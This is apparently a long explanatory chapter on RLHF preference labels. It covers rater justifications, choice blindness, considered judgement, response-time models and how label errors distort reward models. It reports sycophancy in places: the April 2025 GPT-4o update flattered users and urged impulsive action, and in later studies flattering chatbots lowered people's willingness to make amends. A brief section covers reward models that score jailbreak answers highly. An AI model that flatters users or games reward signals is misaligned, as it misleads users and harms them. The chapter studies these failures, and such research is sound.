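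The researchers acknowledge that all these effects are correlations. They controlled for length but not for everything else, so if the better chatbots on Arena also use more headings, some of the 19 points may be due to better content. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, where correctness would probably have mattered much more. The features don't explain all of raters' choices, since on average they provided only about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

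### Changing one feature at a time

A better way to identify a reason is to change one feature, keep the rest the same, and see whether the choice changes. To test for length, a developer could take two responses, A and B, and pad B with words that add no information. One group of raters would compare A with the original B, and a separate group would compare A with the padded B, because a rater who sees both versions may notice the padding and work out what the test is for. If more people choose B after the padding, length was a reason for some of them, though the test doesn't show which ones.

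Padding is easiest to detect as an influence when raters would otherwise choose A and B about equally often. Suppose padding adds 0.5 to B's score in the Bradley–Terry model. If A and B started out equal, B's share of the choices rises from 50% to 62%. If B was already three points ahead, it rises only from 95% to 97%. A developer who tests on easy pairs could therefore conclude that raters ignore length, even though length determines many close choices. The test also needs many raters. A rise from 50% to 62% could easily be due to chance with 100 raters in each group, but probably not with 300.

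Changing one feature of a response without changing others is hard. Shortening an answer usually removes information, and making it sound more confident may remove a caveat that the user needed. A language model that rewrites a response to change its tone may also correct the grammar. In 2024, David Reber and colleagues proposed rewriting the response twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites avoids attributing the effects of rewriting to the feature.

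Researchers have run such tests mostly on reward models, which are easy to query and keep no memory of earlier versions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two responses that a reward model has scored. A language model suggests a feature that might explain the difference in scores, such as a concrete example. The researchers then add the feature to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

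Most of the plausible explanations failed. When GPT-4o suggested the features, 35% to 38% passed both halves of the test, depending on the reward model. If the edits had moved scores up or down at random, 25% would have passed. He and colleagues then trained smaller models on the results of earlier tests, and the best reached 48%. These were explanations of a reward model's scores, so we can't assume that explanations of human choices would fail as often. But the results show that an explanation can fit a pair of responses well and still be wrong about what caused the preference.

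### What raters write when asked

A developer could ask raters for their reasons. NVIDIA did this for HelpSteer2, and raters typically wrote about four sentences. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify these justifications. It classified 90.1% as mentioning qualities close to those in the guidelines, such as relevance and truthfulness, but only 5.9% as mentioning style and 1.4% as mentioning sycophantic qualities, such as agreement with the user. The researchers take this as a sign that their guidance focused raters on the substance of the responses.

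The 5.9% for style counts only comments about qualities such as being friendly, funny or persuasive. Comments that a response was well written (38.0%), concise (19.7%) or well structured (13.5%) counted as close to the guidelines. This is fair, since the guidelines mention formatting and clarity, but it means the 5.9% doesn't measure the influence of length or layout.

The results also depend heavily on the counting method. A search for words such as "accurate" and "wrong" found comments on correctness in 12.9% of justifications, while the language model found them in 61.4%. For length and detail, the figures were 4.0% and 23.6%. The word search surely missed a lot, but Wang and colleagues don't report checking the language model's classifications against human ones.

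The sample was also selective because the researchers analysed one justification per pair, from a rater whose preference matched the combined label. They would have left out a rater who preferred the other response because it was friendlier.

Even a complete and accurate count would show only what raters wrote. They had just scored both responses on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, so those words were fresh in their minds. They also knew what NVIDIA wanted them to prioritise. A rater who preferred a response for its friendly tone has good reason to write that it was more helpful, and may well believe it.

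### Whether people know their own reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977) that people often can't observe what caused their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, and said which was the best quality. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices much as an onlooker would, with plausible theories about why someone would choose that way.

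Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that this went too far, and that it would be more useful to ask when people can report their reasons than whether they can. They also objected that some of the experiments asked participants about effects they couldn't have known about, because the effects were visible only by comparing groups and each participant had been in only one. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that reports are more trustworthy when people say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain themselves later. If so, a rater's note that "this dose looks wrong", made while reading, is more trustworthy than a paragraph written after choosing.

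The main lesson of the stockings study for preference labels is that raters can report some influences more easily than others. A rater who checked a date and found it wrong can probably say so, but one who was swayed by an answer's confident tone, like the crowdworkers in Hosking's study, may be able to report only that the answer seemed more accurate. Justifications will therefore tend to understate the influences that developers worry about most.

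In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

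*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tried a similar test with chatbot responses. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of responses, and in 200 trials the researchers swapped the responses after the choice and asked for a justification. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. Some defended the response they had rejected, some gave only vague praise, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even though they hadn't reported anything wrong.

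Participants may also have noticed some swaps without saying so. The paper cites research in which people's pupils seemed to react to swaps they didn't report. It argues that this makes no difference in practice, because annotation platforms record labels and not pupil sizes, so an unreported swap corrupts the training data whether or not the participant noticed it.

That reply isn't convincing for ordinary labels. Nobody swaps the responses in a normal labelling job, so the platform records the choice the rater actually made. The swaps do cast doubt on the justification, though how much depends largely on whether the person was fooled or just too polite to object. The swaps also suggest that many of the preferences were weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so they may have found the responses hard to tell apart or read them quickly. Someone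 who has read two similar answers once could easily forget which was which and still have had a good reason for the original choice.

Better questions also seem to help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, but an interviewer first guided participants through a detailed description of how they had made some of their choices. Participants detected 80% of the swaps for those choices. A developer can't provide an interviewer for every label, but could interview a few raters this way to find out how they choose.

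Raters' explanations do at least refer to real differences between the responses. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 response pairs from the Community Alignment dataset and compared the features their method detected in each pair with the rater's written explanation, which the method hadn't used. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the roughly four detected features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a random set of features that the method hadn't detected in the pair. The researchers present this as support for their features, but it doesn't show that the features caused the choices, because a rater who invents a reason afterwards will also look for a real difference.

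Even a truthful explanation may leave out how much weight the rater gave a reason. Chen and colleagues describe how two people judging whether one sentence follows from another might both note that the sentences share many words, but only one of them might consider that enough to say that the second follows. Similarly, two raters can both write that a response is "detailed but slightly inaccurate" and choose differently.

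### Whether reasons improve training

If reasons add information to a label, a reward model might learn more when they are included. Wang and colleagues tested this with HelpSteer2. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write a comparison of two responses and then say which was better, using the raters' justifications as examples. They also trained a model of the same design to give only the verdict. They tested both on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one is already marked as better.

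| Model | Overall | Hard chat questions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| Trained on full justifications | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Trained on labels alone | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |

Only the comparison between 88.1 and 90.0 tests the justifications, since those two models otherwise share a design. The Bradley–Terry model also differs in that it scores each response separately and, in this variant, counts a "much better" label three times as much in training as a "slightly better" one.

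Training on justifications lowered the model's overall score. It did slightly better on hard chat questions, which Wang and colleagues consider closest to their training data, but much worse on reasoning questions. Perhaps raters' comments on general prompts are poor examples of how to check maths and code. The researchers suspect that the model works out why a response is better more effectively on its own than by imitating raters' explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 pairs with free-form justifications, and that a larger or more structured set might give a different result.

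But Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) report gains from machine-written reasons in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*. They gave a language model two responses, told it which one was preferred, and asked it to explain why. They trained a chatbot directly on the preferences, with an extra term that rewarded it for predicting the explanation. They report that this needed as little as a third of the data, and that with the same amount of data, it raised the chatbot's win rate against the model it started from by 8 to 9%.

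In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a judge on explanations it had written itself. The model compared two answers several times, and training favoured the explanations whose verdicts matched the human labels. The judge was right 72.4% of the time on creative writing, compared with 69.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels. The differences for maths (85.0% and 84.8%) and code (70.1% and 69.4%) were too small to be significant.

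The explanations mattered most when the training data was biased. Ye and colleagues used maths problems where the preferred answer was correct, and added a misleading clue to some of them by padding the correct answer or changing the format of both answers. They then tested the judge on problems with the clue reversed, so that the wrong answers were padded. When more than about a third of the training pairs had padded answers, a judge trained without explanations did significantly worse than one trained with them. For format changes, the threshold was about a fifth. The explanations made no clear difference on the unmodified test problems.

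These results don't contradict NVIDIA's, because the experiments differ in almost every respect. NVIDIA's model had to imitate explanations written by thousands of raters, and much of its training may have gone into predicting their wording. Machine-written explanations are more uniform, and Ye and colleagues could discard the ones that led to the wrong verdict. Just and colleagues also trained a chatbot rather than a judge, and measured how often its answers won. To find out whether human reasons are worse for training than machine-written ones, researchers would have to test both on the same labels with the same kind of model.

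The machine-written explanations also can't show why the raters chose as they did. Just and colleagues told their model which response had won before asking it to explain the result. Ye and colleagues sometimes did the same, and also used false hints to get explanations for the wrong answer. A language model can therefore defend either response, like the participants who defended a photograph they had rejected. If a rater picked an answer for its length, the model will probably give a more respectable reason, and the chatbot will learn from that reason. This could be an improvement if the answer was in fact better, but it would make a bad label look well supported.

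A correct verdict can also come with a bad explanation. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, soldiers must lay 2,000 metres of line in five days and lay 350 metres a day for the first three. One answer correctly gives 475 metres a day for the last two days, and the other gives 700 because of an arithmetic mistake. The judge picked the correct answer, but in its explanation it described the wrong one as "accurate" and never mentioned the mistake. As training made the judge's verdicts more accurate, its explanations became less consistent with them, perhaps because training on the human labels rewarded only the verdict.

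### What written justifications are good for

A justification can be useful even if it is wrong about what caused the choice, because a developer can check its claims. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the prompt specifies a list marked with lower-case letters, and the rater points out that the losing response uses capitals and gets facts about respiration wrong. A developer can check both claims, and they support the label even if something else led to the rater's choice. A developer can't check a justification like "Response 1 is more helpful." NVIDIA gave raters little guidance on what to write, so a developer could probably get more useful justifications by asking raters to quote the sentence that decided their choice.

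Justifications can also expose labels that don't mean what they seem to. In 7.6% of HelpSteer2's justifications, the rater never said which response was better. Some raters wrote that the two were equal, although they had been forced to choose one. Similarly, if a rater praised a response for comforting the user, a developer who had meant "helpful" to mean "informative" would see that the rater may have understood the word differently.

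Having to write a justification may also make raters read more carefully. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think harder when they know in advance that they will have to justify a judgement and don't know what their audience wants to hear. Detailed guidelines tell raters what the developer wants to hear, which may encourage them to repeat the guidelines' wording. NVIDIA required a justification for every preference, so its data can't show whether writing one changed anyone's choice. A developer could test this by asking a random half of raters for justifications and planting the same factual errors in the responses both halves read. If writing justifications makes raters more careful, the half who write them should miss fewer errors.

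## First reactions and considered judgements

Even if writing justifications makes raters more careful, developers still need to know whether careful raters give better labels. Checking a fact would probably have helped the rater who picked the wrong answer about freezing eggs. But a rater who enjoyed a poem about a goldfish and then spent ten minutes working out why might only talk themselves out of liking it.

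A considered judgement is one that a person makes with the relevant information and enough attention and time, and would uphold on reflection. The philosopher John Rawls set out detailed conditions for such judgements in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951).

### Rawls's conditions

Rawls looked for principles to settle conflicts between people's interests, and he proposed to find them in the judgements of people likely to judge well. Such a judge needs only ordinary intelligence, but has to know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides and try to allow for their own prejudices. They also have to imagine what each interest means to the person who has it, without treating their own preferences as the measure of its worth. Rawls defined these judges without referring to the conclusions they reach, because he wanted to use those conclusions as evidence for his principles.

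He then set seven conditions on the judgement itself.

| Rawls's condition | In preference labelling |
|---|---|
| The judge won't suffer for deciding one way | Developers may drop raters who disagree with their researchers |
| The judge doesn't stand to gain personally | Users often rate advice about their own lives |
| The case is real and of a familiar kind | Raters often judge strangers' prompts without knowing the background |
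| The judge has looked into the facts and heard all sides | Depends on time and on whether raters can look things up |
| The judge feels certain | "Much better" records something similar |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way, at different times | Developers can test this with repeats and several raters |
| The judge didn't decide by consciously applying principles | Conflicts with rating by guideline |

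The condition about personal gain is a problem for feedback from users. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses. A separate rater might be harder to flatter, but would know less about what the user wanted. Long conversations would also become impractical, because someone has to choose a response before the conversation can continue.

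Rawls added the last condition to avoid a circular argument. If a judge decides a case by applying a principle, the decision isn't evidence that the principle is right. For example, NVIDIA's guidelines tell raters to slightly prefer the shorter of two equal responses, so labels from raters who follow that rule can't show that shorter responses are better. The condition doesn't rule out every instruction, since Rawls allows careful study of the facts and even common-sense rules such as keeping promises. A guideline can therefore tell raters to open every link and still leave room for considered judgement, as long as it doesn't tell them which response should win. The circularity matters only if the developer wants to learn something from the raters' judgement, rather than have them apply a policy it has already chosen.

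Rawls's stability condition is too strict for preference labels. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest can't decide, he doesn't count any of their judgements as considered. This condition may suit a search for principles of justice, but it would exclude most judgements of taste. It makes more sense to require only that each rater would stand by their own label.

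### What a better-informed person would want

The argument for collecting considered labels assumes that people's reflective judgements track their interests better than their first reactions do, and that more time and information bring raters closer to their reflective judgements. If both assumptions are true, a developer who cares about users' interests should give raters more time and information.

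In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton gives an example that supports the first premise. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk will make him feel worse while clear fluids would help. Railton argues that what is good for Lonnie depends on what a fully informed version of Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want. Philosophers call theories like this full-information accounts.

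David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the information these accounts require. To compare the lives open to them, people would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences rule out others. For example, someone who has tried many lives can't experience growing up in an Amish community and knowing no other life. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that so much information could change a person's character, and the original person might have no reason to accept the verdict of someone so different. How people respond to the information also depends on the character they start with.

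These objections are strong against appeals to full information about whole lives, but Lonnie needed only one fact, and so did the rater who read about eggs. The objections matter more for a prompt such as "Should I leave my religious order?" Raters can study two replies for an hour and still be judging a life they haven't lived. Rosati doubted that people's own idealised selves could speak for them, and a well-informed stranger has even less claim to do so.

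One could also argue that matters of taste need no reflection. A user who laughs at a joke has enjoyed it, even if later analysis shows that it was derivative. David Hume disagreed in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), arguing that practice and comparison help people notice qualities that others miss. But most users read a chatbot's poem only once, so a developer who wants them to enjoy it should probably collect first reactions. A developer building a tool for poets has more reason to ask for a second reading.

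### When analysing reasons makes choices worse

The best-known evidence against the second premise is a study of strawberry jam. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The average correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

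In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons makes people focus on the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. Rating might also have this effect on NVIDIA's raters, who score each response on five qualities before comparing the two. A developer could test this by having a random half of raters compare first and score afterwards.

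Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for jam, since students can reasonably have different tastes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that analysing reasons could be seen as making preferences better informed, so they used a different test. They had students choose a poster to take home. Students who first analysed their reasons chose different kinds of posters and were less satisfied with them about three weeks later than students who had not. This is better evidence that analysis did harm, because it compares the students' choices with their own later views.

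Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on the task. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like some advertisements, but better at estimating unknown quantities. Judging the advertisements relies on intuition, while people can reason through parts of an estimate.

None of this shows that time or information makes labels worse. The students who analysed their reasons learned nothing new about the jam, unlike a rater who looks up whether eggshells crack in the freezer. The jam study gives reason to be wary of reflection without new information on matters that people judge by feel. It also suggests that a developer who wants written justifications should record the rater's choice first.

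### The GPT-4o update

When a developer relies on users' first reactions, its model can start to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. This happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' reactions and later called this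 the wrong decision.

The account is an early assessment and contains no figures. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. The case also only partly fits the contrast between quick and considered judgements, because the testers were reporting a feeling too, and sycophancy wasn't among the problems they explicitly flagged. But they were experienced designers who had spent a lot of time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. Their judgement was intuitive in Rawls's sense, because it came from familiarity with the case and not from applying a rule.

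OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It said the company would change how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This change would reduce flattery only if people became less satisfied with flattery over time.

### How people rate flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got endorsement rated the responses about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. They also rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to make amends.

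Nobody knew who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right. The researchers addressed this in two other experiments, where 1,605 people imagined being the person whom most Reddit users had blamed in a dispute. Endorsement had even larger effects on how right these participants felt and how willing they were to make amends. However, none of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so part of each difference could come from people's dislike of disapproval.

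More information didn't necessarily protect people either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it was an AI trusted the adviser less and rated its advice lower, but endorsement influenced them just as much.

All the participants gave their ratings straight away. The results show that people reward flattery in their first reactions, but not that they would change their ratings on reflection. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether they would, because the study followed people for three weeks and included a neutral chatbot. Its 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day, or used no chatbot.

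Over three weeks, people consistently rated the flattering chatbot's conversations as more helpful than the neutral one's, and those who used it felt increasingly understood by it. But they were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. They found no significant difference in how much time people spent with others or in their intellectual humility.

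These results suggest that weighting long-term satisfaction would do little to reduce flattery, at least if OpenAI measured it by asking users how satisfied they were with the chatbot. Users know how the conversations feel, but even on reflection they can't notice a shift of 0.19 points that is visible only when researchers compare groups.

Some people may also want flattery on reflection. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, unlabelled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They more often said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day could still prefer the flattering chatbot after thinking it over. Their preference label would then be valid for what they wanted from the conversation, even if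 a developer shouldn't use it as a measure of good advice.

Raters who look for a behaviour may still miss it or not object to it. In *What Users Cannot See*, a chatbot prompted to act as a friend agreed with users' interpretations of events more often than one prompted to act as a therapist, but lay raters rated the personas about equally helpful. They either missed the extra agreement or thought it was fine.

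The experts in that study are an imperfect standard too. Their agreement with each other, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement. The finding that lay raters detected 60% of endorsements is based on 30 instances that both experts marked, and the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The researchers also didn't measure what happened to users, and they acknowledge that agreeing with a user can be appropriate, for example when someone has treated that user unfairly.

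### What response time can show

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, suggests that a developer who wants considered labels would often be wrong to discard the fastest ones. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. A strong preference pushes the total to its threshold quickly, so people make easy choices fast.

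*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) sets the speed of this drift equal to the difference between the two responses' scores. If we ignore the times and look only at the choices, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, apart from the scale of the scores. In the units of the earlier Bradley–Terry formula, with $P$ as the chance of choosing A:

$$\frac{\text{average decision time}}{\text{average time when scores are equal}} = \frac{2(2P - 1)}{r_A - r_B}$$

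| Difference in scores | Higher-scored response chosen | Average decision time, compared with equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 39% |

Deleting the fastest labels would therefore remove many of the clearest preferences. A quick vote for the less popular response isn't especially suspicious either. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) proves that a person who starts halfway between the two thresholds takes the same average time on a given pair whichever option they choose.

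Speed can still come from carelessness, because a hurried rater decides on less evidence. Suppose the hurried rater sets the thresholds half as far away as a careful one does. On a pair with scores two points apart, the careful rater picks the better response 88% of the time. The hurried rater picks it 73% of the time and takes less than a third as long. A careful rater would be that fast only on a pair nearly nine points apart, and would almost never get that pair wrong. A developer who sees only the time can't tell whether the rater was hurried or the pair was easy, but could find out by checking the rater's accuracy on pairs with a known answer.

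The model also doesn't account for reading time. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about a minute and a half for a 356-word answer, so a rater who submits a label after five seconds can't have read it all. The developer can use reading speed to set a reasonable minimum time for each pair. Above that minimum, a slow label could mean that the rater found the choice difficult, read slowly or took a break.

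Response times are most useful for measuring how strong a preference is. If two responses' scores differ by five points, people choose the higher-scoring one 99.3% of the time, and if they differ by seven, 99.9%. Distinguishing a five-point gap from a seven-point gap using choices alone takes many labels, but the average decision time falls from 39% to 29% of the time for equal scores. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines choices and response times for this reason. Response times also take little effort to collect. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that even experiments that weren't designed to study them usually have time stamps.

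Response times could also help show whether raters are individually unsure or disagree with one another, without asking anyone twice. Suppose 73% of labels favour A. If every rater prefers A by one point, decisions will take 92% as long as they would if A and B had equal scores. If 73% of raters prefer A by five points and the rest prefer B by five points, decisions will take only 39% as long. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times in a similar way to estimate the average preference of raters who differ. However, a fast reader could be mistaken for someone with strong preferences and count for more in the average.

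*ResponseRank* tries to reduce this problem by comparing response times only within groups of similar comparisons. However, it tested these times only in simulation. For chatbot responses, it used agreement between raters as the sign of a strong preference, so it doesn't show how well response times work when raters have to read long answers.

### Ways to obtain considered labels

Developers can change the conditions in which a rater judges, though they can't make the rater reflect. The costs below are based on raters earning $20 an hour and taking 90 seconds for a basic comparison, which comes to 50 cents per comparison.

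| Method | Extra work | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Five minutes instead of 90 seconds | $1.67 |
| Fact-checking | Five minutes of searching after the basic comparison | $2.17 |
| Discussion | Two raters compare alone, then talk for five minutes | $4.33 |
| Second look | The same rater compares the pair again days later | $1.00 |
| Outcomes | A message to the user weeks later | Little money, but a long wait and many missing replies |

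More time on its own has the least evidence behind it. The professionals who graded work for *GDPval* often disagreed even after spending over an hour on a comparison. Extra time helps raters who were skimming or who use it to look something up, but not those who have already read both answers and have no way of knowing which is correct.

The evidence for fact-checking is stronger. In 2023, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked people to judge whether claims were true. People were right 59% of the time without help and 73% of the time when they could read relevant passages from Wikipedia. Explanations from ChatGPT helped about as much on average, but when the explanation was wrong, people's accuracy fell to 35%. A developer should therefore give raters sources to check rather than rely on a chatbot's summary of them. Raters could spend the five minutes only on pairs where the answers contradict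 each other, as the answers about eggs do.

Discussion works well when people can recognise the right answer once someone explains it. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with about three-quarters of groups. Discussion can also make people more extreme. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie reported in 2007 that like-minded groups in Colorado held stronger and more uniform views after discussing climate change and other political questions. A developer who uses discussion should save each rater's labels from before and after it. The later labels are probably better if most of the changes follow from an error that someone pointed out, but the earlier ones are more informative if raters merely moved towards the majority on a question of tone.

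A second look gives the rater more time but no new facts. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to estimate quantities twice, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Even then, the second guess added only about a third as much as a guess from another person. For questions of fact, a developer would therefore do better to pay a second rater. Asking the same rater again is more useful for questions of taste, because another person's label can't show whether the rater stands by the choice. But if the rater's two labels differ, the developer has no general reason to trust the later one more.

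Asking about outcomes gives the rater information that nobody had when the choice was made. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using feedback that simulated users gave after learning how their purchases had turned out. In a study with real people, these chatbots helped users achieve their goals more often than chatbots trained on immediate feedback, and users were more satisfied with them. Shopping suits this method because buyers soon find out whether a product does what they need.

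Many outcomes take longer to appear and depend mostly on things other than the advice. The applicant who asked for help with a cover letter might follow good advice and still hear nothing, because the company had already filled the job. Suppose the chance of an interview per application is 3% with one critique and 4% with another. A developer would need about 5,300 applications for each critique to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The developer would also have to ask applicants whether they got interviews rather than which critique helped more, because an applicant who got none may still remember the kinder critique as more helpful.

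## What random and systematic errors do to a trained model

Few developers can pay for fact-checking or discussion for every pair, so most reward models learn from some faulty labels. The harm depends more on whether the errors are biased in one direction than on how many labels are wrong.

### Wrong clicks at random

Suppose raters would choose response A over B with probability $p$ if they always pressed the button they meant to press, but they press the wrong one with probability $e$. The labels then favour A with probability

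$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $e$ is 0.2, then $p'$ is 0.68. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still comes out ahead. To see why, we can rearrange the formula:

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The share of labels favoring A moves closer to 50% but stays above it as long as the error rate $e$ is below one half. At one half the labels are useless, and above it the reward model learns the reverse of what raters meant.

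Random errors still increase the number of labels a developer needs. If a fraction $e$ of labels are wrong, it takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many to tell which of two close responses people prefer. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are. Random errors also shrink large gaps between reward scores more than small ones. With 20% of labels wrong, true gaps of 3 and 5 points become 1.22 and 1.36, so the reward model scores a terrible answer only slightly lower than a bad one.

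### Errors that favour longer answers

Suppose the better of two responses is also the shorter one. Careful raters choose it 70% of the time, but a share $s$ of raters always choose the longer one. A label then favours the better response with probability $0.7(1-s)$, which falls below one half once $s$ exceeds about 29%. If those raters chose at random instead, the better response would still be chosen more than half the time as long as any careful raters remained.

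| Share of faulty raters | Better response chosen, if they take the longer one | Better response chosen, if they toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 56% | 66% |
| 30% | 49% | 64% |
| 40% | 42% | 62% |

When a systematic error leads most labels to favour the worse response, collecting more labels makes the wrong ranking more certain. If 40% of raters judge by length, a majority of 25 labels still favours the better response about 21% of the time. With 101 labels this falls to about 5%, and with 1,001 it almost never happens.

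A developer who looks only at overall accuracy can easily miss this problem. On pairs where the longer response is better, the raters who go by length raise the share of correct labels to 82%. If half the pairs are of each type, 62% of all labels are correct, the same as with the coin tossers. To detect the problem, the developer would have to check accuracy separately on pairs where the shorter response is better.

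The raters who lean one way needn't be a separate group. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions may change what a rater rewards. It proposes ways to test this but reports no experiments. If the changes are independent and centre on each rater's usual view, they average out, as wrong clicks do. If many raters are under strain and it pushes their choices the same way, for example towards more soothing answers, averaging doesn't remove the effect. Shared conditions can also make labels correlated, which makes averages less precise. If any two labels on the same pair of responses had a correlation of 0.05, the average of 1,000 labels would be only about as precise as the average of 20 independent ones.

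### What a reward model learns from a stable split

Raters can also disagree without anyone making an error, but the reward model still gives each response a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, given unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

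Suppose 100 raters judge three critiques of the cover letter. Sixty rank the blunt critique first, the tactful one second and the flattering one last. The other 40 rank the tactful one first, the flattering one second and the blunt one last.

| Critique | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to tactful | Preferred to flattering | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tactful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
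| Flattering | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The tactful critique wins, although most raters prefer the blunt one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores the tactful critique 0.3 points above the blunt one and so predicts that 58% of raters will choose it over the other, but only 40% do. If the developer had left out the flattering critique, the blunt one would have won.

One could defend this result as a compromise, since nobody ranks the tactful critique last. But raters can manipulate it. If the 60 who like bluntness pretended to prefer flattery to tact, the blunt critique would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

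The Borda count also gives too little weight to strong preferences. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. A poorer minority badly needs the information, but training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The researchers prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the rater. They also prove that training recovers the right order if the random variation around each response's average value is independent and follows the same well-behaved distribution for every response.

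In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, raters followed an instruction about helpfulness for half of the comparisons and one about harmlessness for the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on this data on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The raters may all have followed their instructions correctly, but the reward model had no information about which instruction applied to each label.

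### Experiments with corrupted labels

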